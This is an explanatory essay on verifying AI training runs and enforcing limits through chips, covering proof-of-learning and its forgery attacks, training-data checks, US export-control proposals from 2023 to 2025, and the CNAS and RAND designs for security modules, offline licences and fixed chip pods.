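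Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had already proposed a cheaper check. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to help companies check training work that they had outsourced. The verifier picks a checkpoint W_i and repeats only the next *k* training steps with the declared data. This gives a new set of weights, W′_(i+k), and the verifier accepts the segment if these are close enough to the declared ones:

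‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

The tolerance ε is necessary because two honest repetitions of the same training rarely give identical weights. Chips round their results, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so small discrepancies build up. Jia and colleagues argued that someone with only the final weights could not fake a training history using less computation than training itself, because running training backwards takes at least as much.

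A check that makes forging a training history cost at least as much as the training itself is enough to deter a thief who wants to save money. Under a treaty, the forger is the developer, who has the real history to work from and may be willing to spend twice the original cost to hide it. Shavit therefore defined a stricter goal, proof-of-training-transcript, in which the verifier should accept only the original history or something very close to it. No known method could achieve this with certainty, and the paper left it as an open problem.

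To help the verifier, the paper suggested that the developer could log a fingerprint of its data and settings before training, when it could not yet know what weights a later snapshot would contain. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a forger could not prepare for them.

Shavit proposed keeping the developer's data and weights secret by using a neutral cluster of chips with no outside connection. The developer would first give the verifier only fingerprints of its records. Later it would load the records into the cluster, which would check them against the fingerprints, repeat the chosen segments of training and report only whether they passed. Both sides would have to trust the cluster, and its chips would need to be similar enough to the original training chips to reproduce their results.

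### Forged training records

About five months after proof-of-learning was published, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described an attack on it. The attacker starts with the stolen final weights and invents a series of checkpoints that lead up to them in tiny steps. The attacker then alters the training examples so that training on them barely changes the weights. A verifier who repeats a segment ends up with almost the same weights the segment started with, and these are close enough to the next invented checkpoint to pass.

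Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that this attack needed an unusually lax test, with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%. It failed when they cut both by a factor of ten. But the team, which included most of the original designers, then found attacks that needed less computation and worked under a range of settings. To save computation, the original verifier reran only the segments with the largest weight changes, so a forger could steer it towards segments that would pass. The tolerance was also a weakness, because nobody could say exactly how much discrepancy honest training produces. The team concluded that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of how training works.

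*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if a forgery succeeded, two different records would lead to the same model, one with certain training examples and one without. A developer could then show inspectors the record that left out the forbidden data.

Shavit's design is harder to fool than proof-of-learning alone, because a forged training history also has to match snapshots that the chips took at unpredictable moments. But each snapshot covers only part of the weights, so the forger has some freedom in inventing the rest. Shavit argues intuitively, but does not prove, that this freedom would not help much.

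### Verifying the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud took up part of the open problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (July 2023). Their goal, proof-of-training-data, was to show a verifier which data had produced a given set of weights, even if the developer could spend any feasible amount on deception. They found several tests that make forgery harder, but no provably secure method.

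One of these ties the run to its data from the beginning. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. The developer must calculate the seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a fingerprint function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and *r* is a number the developer chooses to allow more than one experiment on the same data. Changing one character of one example changes the seed, the starting weights and the entire order of the examples. A forger therefore cannot secretly alter the data from a real run to support a false account of it.

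Another test relies on a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in language models, which is that a model remembers a text best just after training on it. They measured this by comparing the model's loss, meaning its prediction error, on the text with its average loss on texts held back from training:

memorisation = average loss on held-back texts − loss on this text

If the declared history is true, memorisation of each batch should jump at the next checkpoint and then slowly fade. The verifier can check for this pattern by running the model on 1% of the data, without repeating any training. Together with the seed check, this takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original run.

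The same measurement gives an upper bound on how much declared data the developer secretly skipped. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold for the jump in memorisation so that 10% of held-back texts fall below it. Few texts that the model trained on should fall below it. If 4% of the declared texts do, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of the batch.

Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of cheating on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments):

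- *Joining two runs together* to hide the early part of one caused a sudden jump in the weights, and the later model showed no memory of the earlier data.
- *Inventing checkpoints in between* hid the jump, but the invented checkpoints did not show the expected memorisation.
- *Skipping declared data* showed up in the memorisation test even when only 5% was missing.
- *Adding undeclared data* did not show up in that test at all, because the verifier cannot test for texts it does not know about. Repeating the affected segment did reveal it.

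The last result is the most worrying for a treaty. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments of the training run would escape detection. Repeating a few random segments would probably expose data spread through the whole run, and a large amount in one place would make the weights change suspiciously fast there. Modest additions hardly matter for a rule about total computing, but they matter a great deal for a ban on particular content or for finding a hidden back door in the model.

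The tests also depend on the memorisation pattern holding in general. Choi and colleagues found that it grew stronger in larger models, up to the billion weights they examined, but weaker towards the end of training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh objected that the pattern may not always appear.

Srivastava and colleagues worked on removing the discrepancies between chips, so that the auditor would not have to allow a margin of error that a forger could exploit. The trainer and the auditor both calculate more precisely than the model requires and then round the results. When a result is very close to a rounding boundary, one chip can round it up and another down, so the trainer records its choice and the auditor copies it. The method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, both for an image model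 with 23 million weights and for further training of a GPT-2 model with 117 million. If the two sides disagree, they can compare fingerprints of their checkpoints to find the exact step where their results first differed. An exact match is much stronger evidence than a near match, but the auditor has to repeat the whole run.

These experiments are tiny by the standards of leading models. In June 2026, *OVIG* (2026) still described exact repetition as difficult in the highly optimised systems that developers use, and cryptographic proofs of training as requiring too much computation for routine use on large models. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, got further by recording a compact fingerprint after every update and repeating only a few updates chosen at random. On a model with 2 billion weights, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. However, their fast version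 relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer and that the trainer supposedly cannot alter or imitate. That may be secure enough for its intended use, a scientific leaderboard, but a government could have the resources to reverse-engineer the program.

### The limits that Shavit admitted

By 2023, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to upgrade or even find them. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as newer ones outperformed them. Until then, secret training runs below a certain size could go unnoticed if they used these older chips.

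The design does not cover small training runs, some of which could still do serious harm, such as one that trains the vision system of a terrorist's drone. It also leaves out gaming chips. In 2023 an H100 could exchange data with other chips at 900 gigabytes a second and a top gaming card at only 64, so large runs on gaming cards were slow and expensive. Shavit warned that better methods might change this, but considered it ethically unacceptable to extend the monitoring to everyone's personal computer.

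The design also cannot control a model that already exists. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them without leaving a trace and run them on ordinary hardware. An inspection that finds a forbidden run a month after it ended could still expose the violation, but it may come too late to stop the model from spreading. To catch a run before it finishes, the verifier must lower the limit and inspect more chips.

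### The design and the training methods of 2026

Shavit's 2023 guess of 30 million chips has held up well. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five leading developers were using about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing probably happens elsewhere. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These figures suggest a world stock of more than 30 million H100 equivalents in late 2026.

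With a stock of that size, catching a run of 10^27 operations, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run, would take only about 2,300 inspections a year. But a limit that high would miss many strong models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to the company's chief science officer in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, wants a treaty to ban runs above 10^24 operations (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). Under the 2023 formula, detecting such runs would take about 2.3 million inspections a year and eight times as many inspectors as the nuclear agency has.

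Training itself has changed more. Until about 2023, developers improved language models mainly by pre-training them on more text, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Since then they have added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The model produces this training data as it attempts the tasks, so the developer cannot fingerprint the data in advance. Shavit noted this problem for early commitments, and Choi and colleagues said that their protocol did not apply to reinforcement learning.

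Part of the protocol can still work. Choi and colleagues allow for training in stages, with a new seed for each stage, as long as the developer has that stage's data before the stage starts. This would suit methods in which the model writes a large set of answers and then trains on them. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern training after pre-training as many such rounds. But the seed doesn't help when the model writes new answers between small updates.

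A verifier could still repeat a segment of reinforcement learning, but this means regenerating the model's attempts as well as repeating the updates. Generating the attempts takes most of the time, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). If the verifier instead accepts the recorded attempts as genuine, the developer could hide forbidden material among them. The verifier could check whether the model at that checkpoint was likely to have written each attempt. This test seems promising, but developers speed up generation with approximations that can change what the model writes, so some genuine records might look suspicious.

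On the other hand, reinforcement learning makes a large run easier to find. Shavit cautiously assumed that a cheating developer would use every chip at full speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that real pre-training runs at 15–35% of full speed and reinforcement learning at only 5–20%. At 20%, a run takes five times as much chip time as it would at full speed, so a fifth of the inspections would be enough. This holds only if the developer does all the work on monitored chips. Generating attempts at problems requires much less communication between chips than updating the weights, so a developer might be able to move that part to unmonitored gaming cards.

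Inspectors would also find chips doing many things other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generating data and other research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 about half of OpenAI's computing went to research and the other half to serving users. If final runs still took 10% of research computing, about one in twenty of OpenAI's chips was working on one.

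Shavit's design requires a transcript for every snapshot that inspectors collect from training, because a portion of the weights does not reveal how large the training run was. Developers would therefore have to keep full records of thousands of experiments, including failures they would probably prefer not to disclose. A snapshot from a chip that was generating text would identify the model, but would not show whether the text went to a customer or was used for training.

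Developers also build new models on old ones. OpenAI used the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, as the basis for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Shavit suggested that every run should start from random weights, to stop developers from splitting one long run into several short ones, but this would forbid building on existing models. Jia and colleagues had a more workable rule, which allows a run to start from an existing model if that model has its own valid proof. The verifier could then add up the computing used along the whole chain of models. A treaty would have to apply its limit to this total, or a developer could stay under the limit at every stage and still exceed it overall.

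Limits on training also don't cover the computing that a model uses afterwards, when it works through a problem at length before answering. Ruiloba Portilla compared models on a test of difficult science questions and found that those trained with about a tenth as much computing needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the larger ones reached with about 111,000. The gains from using more tokens eventually levelled off in these data, and models with more training still did better with any given number of tokens, so training limits kept some of their value. Tillman (2026) cautions in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some newer models keep improving well beyond the amount of computing they used on any one task in training. Developers can also train the next model on the current one's long answers, and the computing that produced those answers counts towards a limit only if the rule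 includes it.

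## First US government interest in on-chip mechanisms, October 2023 to January 2025

On 25 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its revised controls on AI chips, along with seven questions for the public. In section D.2, BIS asked for "technical solutions" that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train powerful general-purpose models. Chips with such a feature could be exempt from the controls. Shavit's design, published seven months earlier, relied on inspectors to find large training runs, whereas BIS was asking for chips that would enforce a limit themselves.

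### The offer to chip makers

BIS gave an example of a product that might qualify: a fixed set of up to 256 AI chips, sold together with the processors and network cards they need. The chips could exchange data with one another at high speed, but with the outside world at no more than 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. Limiting one direction would probably be enough, because chips that train a model together have to both send and receive updates. Each device would identify itself to the others with a digital signature, using a private key held in a tamper-proof circuit inside the device. This would presumably stop a buyer from adding more chips to the set.

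A single set of 256 H100s would be too slow to train a leading model. At their peak rate, the chips would need about 16 months to perform the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4. At a third of that rate, which is more realistic, they would need about four years.

To go faster, the owner would have to connect many sets, and the limit of 1 gigabyte per second would then slow the exchange of data between them. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each weight's update takes up two bytes, and the sets exchange all their updates after every training step. Each exchange would take 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Over 50,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take more than three years.

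A chip maker with an exempt product could have sold it to China without needing a licence under the AI chip controls. BIS would probably have refused a licence to send an ordinary H100 there. BIS asked for proposals that would be difficult to circumvent, and for estimates of the cost, the time needed to bring them to market and the likely demand. It also invited other hardware designs that could limit the training of large models.

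The example soon became outdated. In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips work separately and exchange updates only once every 500 steps. In the calculation above, this would cut the total exchange time from three years to a little over two days. The researchers had tried it only on models with up to 400 million weights, so it was unclear whether it would work for the models that worried BIS. But BIS would have had to predict how training methods would develop, because a limit fixed in the hardware would be hard to tighten once the chips were in China.

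The exemption would also have been a bigger risk for BIS than a chip that only reports its location. If Chinese engineers had defeated the limit on an exempt product, they would have had large clusters of advanced chips that the US had allowed them to buy. Smugglers who defeat a location check leave the government roughly where it was without one.

### The replies from industry and researchers

The Bureau of Industry and Security had received 41 comments by mid-February 2024. Several organisations discussed only its other questions, on topics such as cloud computing, foreign employees and the definition of a supercomputer. CSET (2024), for example, wrote about Chinese companies' access to foreign cloud services. It recommended against new restrictions on American cloud providers, partly because Chinese customers could switch to non-American ones.

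The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, answered for chip makers. It devoted one paragraph to section D.2 and advised caution about "on-chip governance". Its main worry was that foreign customers might avoid American chips if they thought the US government could monitor how they used them, and that the lost sales could cost more than building the mechanism. It also thought such mechanisms were very unlikely to be able to track semiconductors, since the industry ships more than a trillion a year.

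The trillion figure is barely relevant to the proposal because it includes the cheap chips in cars and household appliances. BIS was asking only about advanced AI chips, and about limiting their use rather than tracking them.

The argument about sales is stronger, because American chip companies make more than 80% of their sales abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association also said in its comment that foreign companies were already avoiding American parts for fear of export rules they could not fully understand. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* reports survey evidence that 51% of the council's members had lost sales because customers worried that US-China tensions would interrupt supplies.

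However, those customers feared losing access to American products, and BIS was offering to restore some of it. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 might well prefer a limited American product to a weaker Chinese one. The association did not discuss that choice, and it provided none of the estimates of cost, timing or demand that BIS had requested.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, was much more enthusiastic. On 21 February 2024, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) recommended a pilot programme in the institute's *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*. They argued that export controls treat harmless and harmful users in China alike, while hardware could restrict particular uses and so let American firms keep selling to low-risk Chinese customers. They also thought that hardware rules would be harder to evade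 than ordinary export controls, which smugglers were already getting around.

On feasibility, they pointed out that the H100 already had a secure enclave, and described a demonstration that FLI had built with the start-up Mithril Security. In it, the owner of an AI model lends the model to another company, which runs it on its own computers. The hardware stops the borrower from copying the weights, gives the owner a trustworthy record of how much computing the model does, and lets the owner switch the model off.

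This is weak evidence that BIS's idea would work. The borrower has to use the enclave because the owner will not supply the model without it. A company training its own model could leave the enclave off, unless the chip required it. The team also used Intel's general-purpose processors instead of AI chips. Chaudhry and Klein acknowledged that the system might be too slow for practical use and needed better protection against some hardware attacks.

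For section D.2, they suggested that a chip could require remote approval if it detected that it was part of a cluster above a certain size or speed. They also suggested that the government could require a licence and monitoring for large training runs. They asked BIS to consider requiring secure enclaves on advanced chips, and to work with chip makers to test them.

These proposals went well beyond a voluntary exemption and would probably have made the industry's problem with foreign customers worse. Chaudhry and Klein answered the privacy objection by saying the hardware didn't need a secret channel to users' data. But a foreign company could accept that and still refuse to buy a chip that needed an American official's permission to run.

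CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), published the same day, focused on smuggling and recommended a chip registry and random inspections. It gives only its authors' personal views. Shavit's plan had included both measures to verify training runs, but the comment proposed them as ways to find chips that had gone to forbidden buyers. It estimated that, without better enforcement, buyers linked to China might be able to smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year by 2025.

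That would be roughly enough to train a leading general-purpose model. But the CNAS commenters noted that the best models for a single type of task, such as writing code or predicting protein sequences, needed only tens to hundreds of controlled chips. They expected such models to become increasingly useful for the military and surveillance purposes that BIS was trying to obstruct.

This was a serious problem for the exemption, because a set of 256 chips could train many of those models. BIS recognised that its example would still allow training at a small or medium scale. It would have given up some control over specialised models in exchange for a firmer limit on the largest general-purpose ones. BIS had not introduced the exemption by the time the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

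### Reporting large training runs

Five days after BIS published its questions, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required AI developers to tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations, about five times the estimated number used to train GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Developers also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and report the results of its safety tests.

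The order also required companies to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that had fast connections between its machines and could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. About 50,000 H100s would reach that figure at their peak 8-bit rate. Running at a third of its peak, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. An official could therefore use the list of clusters to see which companies were capable of a reportable training run.

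But the government still depended on what companies chose to tell it, and cloud providers could not easily check that information. The Software & Information Industry Association (2024), replying to BIS in January 2024, said that providers generally cannot see what their customers are computing because the customers' data is encrypted. The association used this to argue against placing reporting duties on providers. This limitation is also a good argument for chips that count operations privately inside a trusted execution environment, although the association did not propose them.

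In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would require companies to report quarterly. In response, the Future of Life Institute (2024) asked for a chip registry and for standards that would gradually require more direct evidence about registered chips. On-chip mechanisms that verify a chip's location and use could provide this evidence, which BIS could compare with the companies' reports. The mechanisms would then have helped the US government supervise American developers, rather than verify a treaty or enforce export controls.

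BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

### The Senate roadmap and the AI Diffusion rule

In May 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy. They encouraged the relevant Senate committees to investigate whether new legal powers were needed to deal with AI's growing capabilities and, as part of this, whether on-chip security mechanisms for high-end AI chips were feasible.

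The senators only made a suggestion and didn't specify what the on-chip mechanisms should do. But they were considering new powers, while BIS had asked only about an exemption that chip makers could ignore. A year later, other members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a mechanism.

On 13 January 2025, the Biden administration issued its last major rule on AI chips, the AI Diffusion rule. It took a different approach, aiming to control where large numbers of advanced chips went. Buyers in 18 allied countries faced no restrictions, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could buy, although companies could obtain more for data centres that met certain security standards.

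The administration said the rule would help stop smuggling, but the companies running approved data centres were mainly responsible for the safeguards there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required these companies to have a good record, or a credible plan, on physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. They also had to be free of ties to certain foreign military and intelligence organisations. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists further requirements for supply chain security and for meeting the US government's high standard for cloud services. BIS did not require chip makers to build location checks or limits on use into their products.

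Such standards can work when a data centre operator wants to keep its approval, but they do much less to stop a buyer who lies about where the chips are going and never applies for approval.

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and later replace it. BIS also told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a private copy of the regulations, still included the data-centre guidelines in August 2026.

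When Biden left office, American chip makers could still leave on-chip mechanisms out of their products. Neither BIS's question nor the senators' suggestion had come with development funding or a technical standard.

Proposals to sell chips in fixed sets continued outside the government. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends this approach alongside limits on data exchange, licences that work offline, and ways to verify a chip's location. It proposes introducing these requirements in stages because some mechanisms might need years of research before they are secure. Location checks based on how quickly a chip responds could be introduced much sooner, since they would use functions that advanced chips already have.

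## The January 2024 designs from CNAS and RAND

In January 2024 two American think tanks described how chips might enforce the kind of limit BIS had asked about. On 8 January CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. On 18 January the RAND Corporation published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues.

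The RAND team looked for products that could qualify for BIS's exemption, and their paper's subtitle includes the control numbers for AI chips and for computers that contain them. According to RAND's summary, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the team discussed two mechanisms, along with possible attacks and defences.

CNAS wanted a single platform that would first enforce export controls but could also support rules governments had not yet written. It argued that the existing controls had to be broad to work, which hurt American firms and gave other countries a reason to build supply chains without them. If chips could restrict forbidden buyers, CNAS argued, the government could aim its controls at particular users and uses. Developers could later use the same hardware to prove the size of their training runs under international agreements.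 Ten months earlier, Shavit had proposed roughly the opposite order, starting with the verification of agreed rules and hoping that this might let the US relax its export controls.

### A security module on every chip

The core of CNAS's design is a hardened security module, a protected component that every high-performance data-centre AI chip would carry. It would work as follows:

1. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are genuine and up to date.
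2. If the chip needs an operating licence, the module checks that it has a current one for that particular chip.
3. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.
4. If both succeed, the approved firmware runs. It can then limit what the owner does with the chip, or attest to what the chip is doing.

Ordinary secure boot does not include a licence check, and it lets an owner keep running old firmware until someone raises the minimum version number. CNAS wanted to force owners to install a corrected version when someone found a flaw. A chip with no internet connection cannot check for new versions, but the regulator could refuse to renew its licence until the chip attested that it was running the corrected one. Governments could also send out changes to export rules as software updates, without waiting for new hardware.

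For verification, the chip's owner would make a claim about a computation, such as how large a training run was or what data it used, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) would produce evidence for the claim. CNAS noted that Executive Order 14110 had special rules for models trained on biological sequences, so a regulator might want proof of which dataset a developer had used. It suggested using Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's method to provide that proof.

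A trusted execution environment (TEE) cannot make a chip's owner submit to checks. CNAS proposed an operating licence that the manufacturer or regulator could decline to renew if the owner refused a legally required check or had acquired the chip illegally. The licence would address the same problem in the Future of Life Institute's demonstration, where a company training its own model could leave the enclave off.

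CNAS expected that governments would have to supplement the module by tracking who owned each data-centre chip and inspecting some chips where tampering was a concern.

### Three kinds of adversary

How much protection the module needs depends on who is trying to defeat it. CNAS distinguished three settings, whose definitions O'Gara and colleagues later adopted:

- In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. Well-tested firmware with ordinary secure boot may be enough. A large cloud company that depends on government contracts would probably belong here.
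- In a *covertly adversarial* setting, attackers will spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery. Tamper-evident hardware can deter them if inspectors visit occasionally. This is the adversary that Shavit had in mind.
- In an *openly adversarial* setting, attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. Inspectors are of little use, so the hardware has to be close to tamper-proof.

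A smuggled chip in a military laboratory is in the openly adversarial setting, so the use that CNAS put first can require the strongest protection.

CNAS proposed a staged rollout. In the short term, manufacturers would send a firmware update to exported chips, adding an early operating licence linked to the terms of the export licence. CNAS recommended this for exports that were going ahead anyway to places with a high risk of smuggling. If someone defeated the firmware, the government would be no worse off than if it had approved the same sale without it. The next step would be tamper-evident hardware, and later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department could match its export licences to the security of each product, allowing a well-protected chip into countries where it would refuse a less secure one.

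CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading firms between 18 months and 4 years of serious work. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that CNAS allowed another four years for the new chips to spread. Work that began in January 2024 would therefore have produced widespread secure chips between mid-2029 and early 2032. If firms began in January 2027, the range would be mid-2032 to early 2035.

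### Market access as the incentive

Chip makers would have to do most of this work, and they had little reason to build a feature that restricts their customers. CNAS suggested rewarding them with access to export markets, which would not require public money. It borrowed the idea from vaccine development, where governments have guaranteed a market for products that did not yet exist. The Commerce Department would specify a set of security features and promise that firms that built them could sell more chips abroad. It might promise not to extend the controls to more countries, to stop refusing sales to lower-risk customers in China by default, or to replace broad controls with narrower ones on particular users.

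The weak point is that a chip maker could reasonably have doubted such a promise and decided to wait, since a four-year engineering project can outlast a president. A year after CNAS's report, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule limited sales to most of the world, which the first of these promises would have ruled out. The Trump administration then abandoned the rule within months.

CNAS also recommended that the president set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre chips. NIST would also help fund research outside the chip companies, for instance on tamper-proof enclosures. The Department of Homeland Security would pay people to find flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of existing AI chips. The State and Commerce Departments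 would seek common standards with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

The prize was probably the least expensive of the report's useful ideas. Much of the argument over these mechanisms depends on how much an attack would cost, and a prize would have produced some evidence about that before anyone designed a new chip.

CNAS also noted that a government could require the features without using them immediately, so that they would be ready for a new threat. This makes sense for an agency that cannot predict what AI will be able to do in five years. A foreign buyer might disagree, because the chip would contain controls before anyone had written the rules for their future use.

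### Offline licensing

Offline licensing, one of RAND's two mechanisms, uses a version of the operating licence that expires after a set amount of use. It is called "offline" because the chip doesn't need a connection to the regulator. The licence is a small file, which the data centre's staff can load onto a machine that has no internet connection.

The mechanism has three parts: a licence that grants an amount of use, a meter that records use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The RAND team listed several things a chip could meter, each of which relates to a different aspect of AI work. O'Gara and colleagues, who include RAND's lead author Kulp, give this list:

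| What the chip measures | What it relates to |
|---|---|
| Use of floating-point circuits | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Use of integer circuits | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Weights, intermediate results and training data |
| Data sent over fast links between chips | Training or running a model on many chips |
| Data sent over the link to the host computer | Saving checkpoints, loading data, training on many chips |
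| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the owner uses the chip |

The throttle can also be selective. A chip without a licence might keep calculating at full speed but lose its fast links to other chips, so its owner could still run small jobs.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, turned the idea into a specific procedure three months later. Petrie chose to meter clock cycles, the regular ticks that set the pace of a chip's work. All AI chips can count them, and they correspond closely to time in use. Suppose a regulator signs a licence with the contents "chip 7041, licence 12, 10^15 cycles":

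1. The chip checks the regulator's signature, using a public key stored in its firmware.
2. It checks that its own number is 7041 and that 12 is higher than the number of any licence it has used before.
3. It permanently records that it has used licence 12, and adds 10^15 cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops and looks for another valid licence.

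An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles a second, so this licence would last about 6.4 days. The owner cannot use a copy on chip 7042, because the chip numbers would not match, or load it into chip 7041 again, because that chip has already used number 12. Changing the limit from 10^15 cycles to 10^16 would invalidate the signature.

At its peak rate, the chip could perform about 1.1 × 10^21 operations on one such licence. A training run of 10^27 operations would use at least 910,000 licences, or about nine for each chip in a cluster of 100,000. At a more realistic third of the peak rate, each chip would need 27. A regulator who stopped issuing licences could halt the run within a week if the owner had not saved any. Petrie suggested requiring chips to attest that they had used their old licences before the regulator issued more.

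If the owner of chip 7041 secretly sold it to a forbidden buyer on the third day, the chip would stop working about three days later unless the seller kept requesting licences for it. The seller would have to keep lying to the regulator about still having the chip, and an inspection could expose the lie at any time. Offline licensing helps much less if nobody inspects, because the seller can forward each new licence to the buyer.

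An attacker who can rewrite the chip's record of used licences can use one licence forever. The safest record is a row of tiny fuses, because a chip can't restore a fuse after burning it, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With one fuse per licence, 100 fuses would cover about 21 months of 6.4-day licences. To cover five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, and a stolen chip could run for that long. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because in Petrie's simplest design a chip loses the unused part of its licence when it powers off.

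Attackers might also interfere with the meter, so Petrie, following the RAND team, suggested comparing several measurements. A mismatch, such as a day at full power but only an hour's worth of counted cycles, would suggest tampering, and the chip could then cancel the rest of its licence. A thief who stole the regulator's private key could write valid licences for every chip, so Petrie proposed requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group.

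Petrie thought a basic firmware version could be ready in 3 months and a more robust one in 6, with deployment possible within a year. The programming would probably be simpler than for Nvidia's mining limiter, since the firmware only has to count cycles, not recognise a forbidden calculation. But a mistake like Nvidia's release of a driver without the limiter would still be serious, because a faulty release of licensing firmware would remain usable on any chip not yet updated to a later version.

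Another problem is getting the firmware update onto chips already sold. Petrie suggested making the update a condition of the warranty, or of favourable treatment for future purchases. Those incentives might work for a cloud company, but someone with smuggled chips would have no reason to install the update.

RAND designed offline licensing for export controls, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes it as a "pause button" that would let a treaty body halt large AI projects by refusing to renew licences. The same cryptography would work, but each country would give foreigners a say over its own data centres.

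### The fixed set

RAND's other mechanism, the fixed set, resembles the example product in BIS's request. It is a group of chips, or pod, with fast links inside and a slow connection to the outside. Each chip in the pod links only to other chips that the manufacturer has approved for it, and it should stop working if it detects altered firmware or an additional chip.

The important choice is how slow to make the outside connection. BIS had suggested 1 gigabyte a second, but the DiLoCo training method might soon have made that limit too high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which adapts RAND's idea for use in treaties, gives a much stricter example, with 400 gigabits a second inside the pod and 1 megabit a second outside it.

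Take a model with 70 billion weights, each with a two-byte update. One full exchange of updates is 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits:

- Inside the pod, at 400 gigabits a second, it takes 2.8 seconds.
- Between pods, at BIS's 1 gigabyte a second, it takes 140 seconds.
- Between pods, at 1 megabit a second, it takes 13 days.

DiLoCo exchanges updates once every 500 steps, so a run of 50,000 steps needs 100 exchanges. BIS's limit would add less than four hours to the whole run, while the stricter limit would add about three and a half years. But an owner who found a way to compress the updates a hundredfold would cut that longer delay to 13 days.

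A strict bandwidth limit also hinders ordinary work. At one megabit a second, a pod can send out roughly 31,000 tokens of text a second. That might be enough for a small pod, but 256 chips serving a popular model could probably write faster. Loading a new 140-gigabyte model at that speed would take 13 days. The 2025 proposal therefore suggests separate limits for each direction. A pod with a fast inbound connection and a slow outbound one could load models quickly and still be unable to share its training updates.

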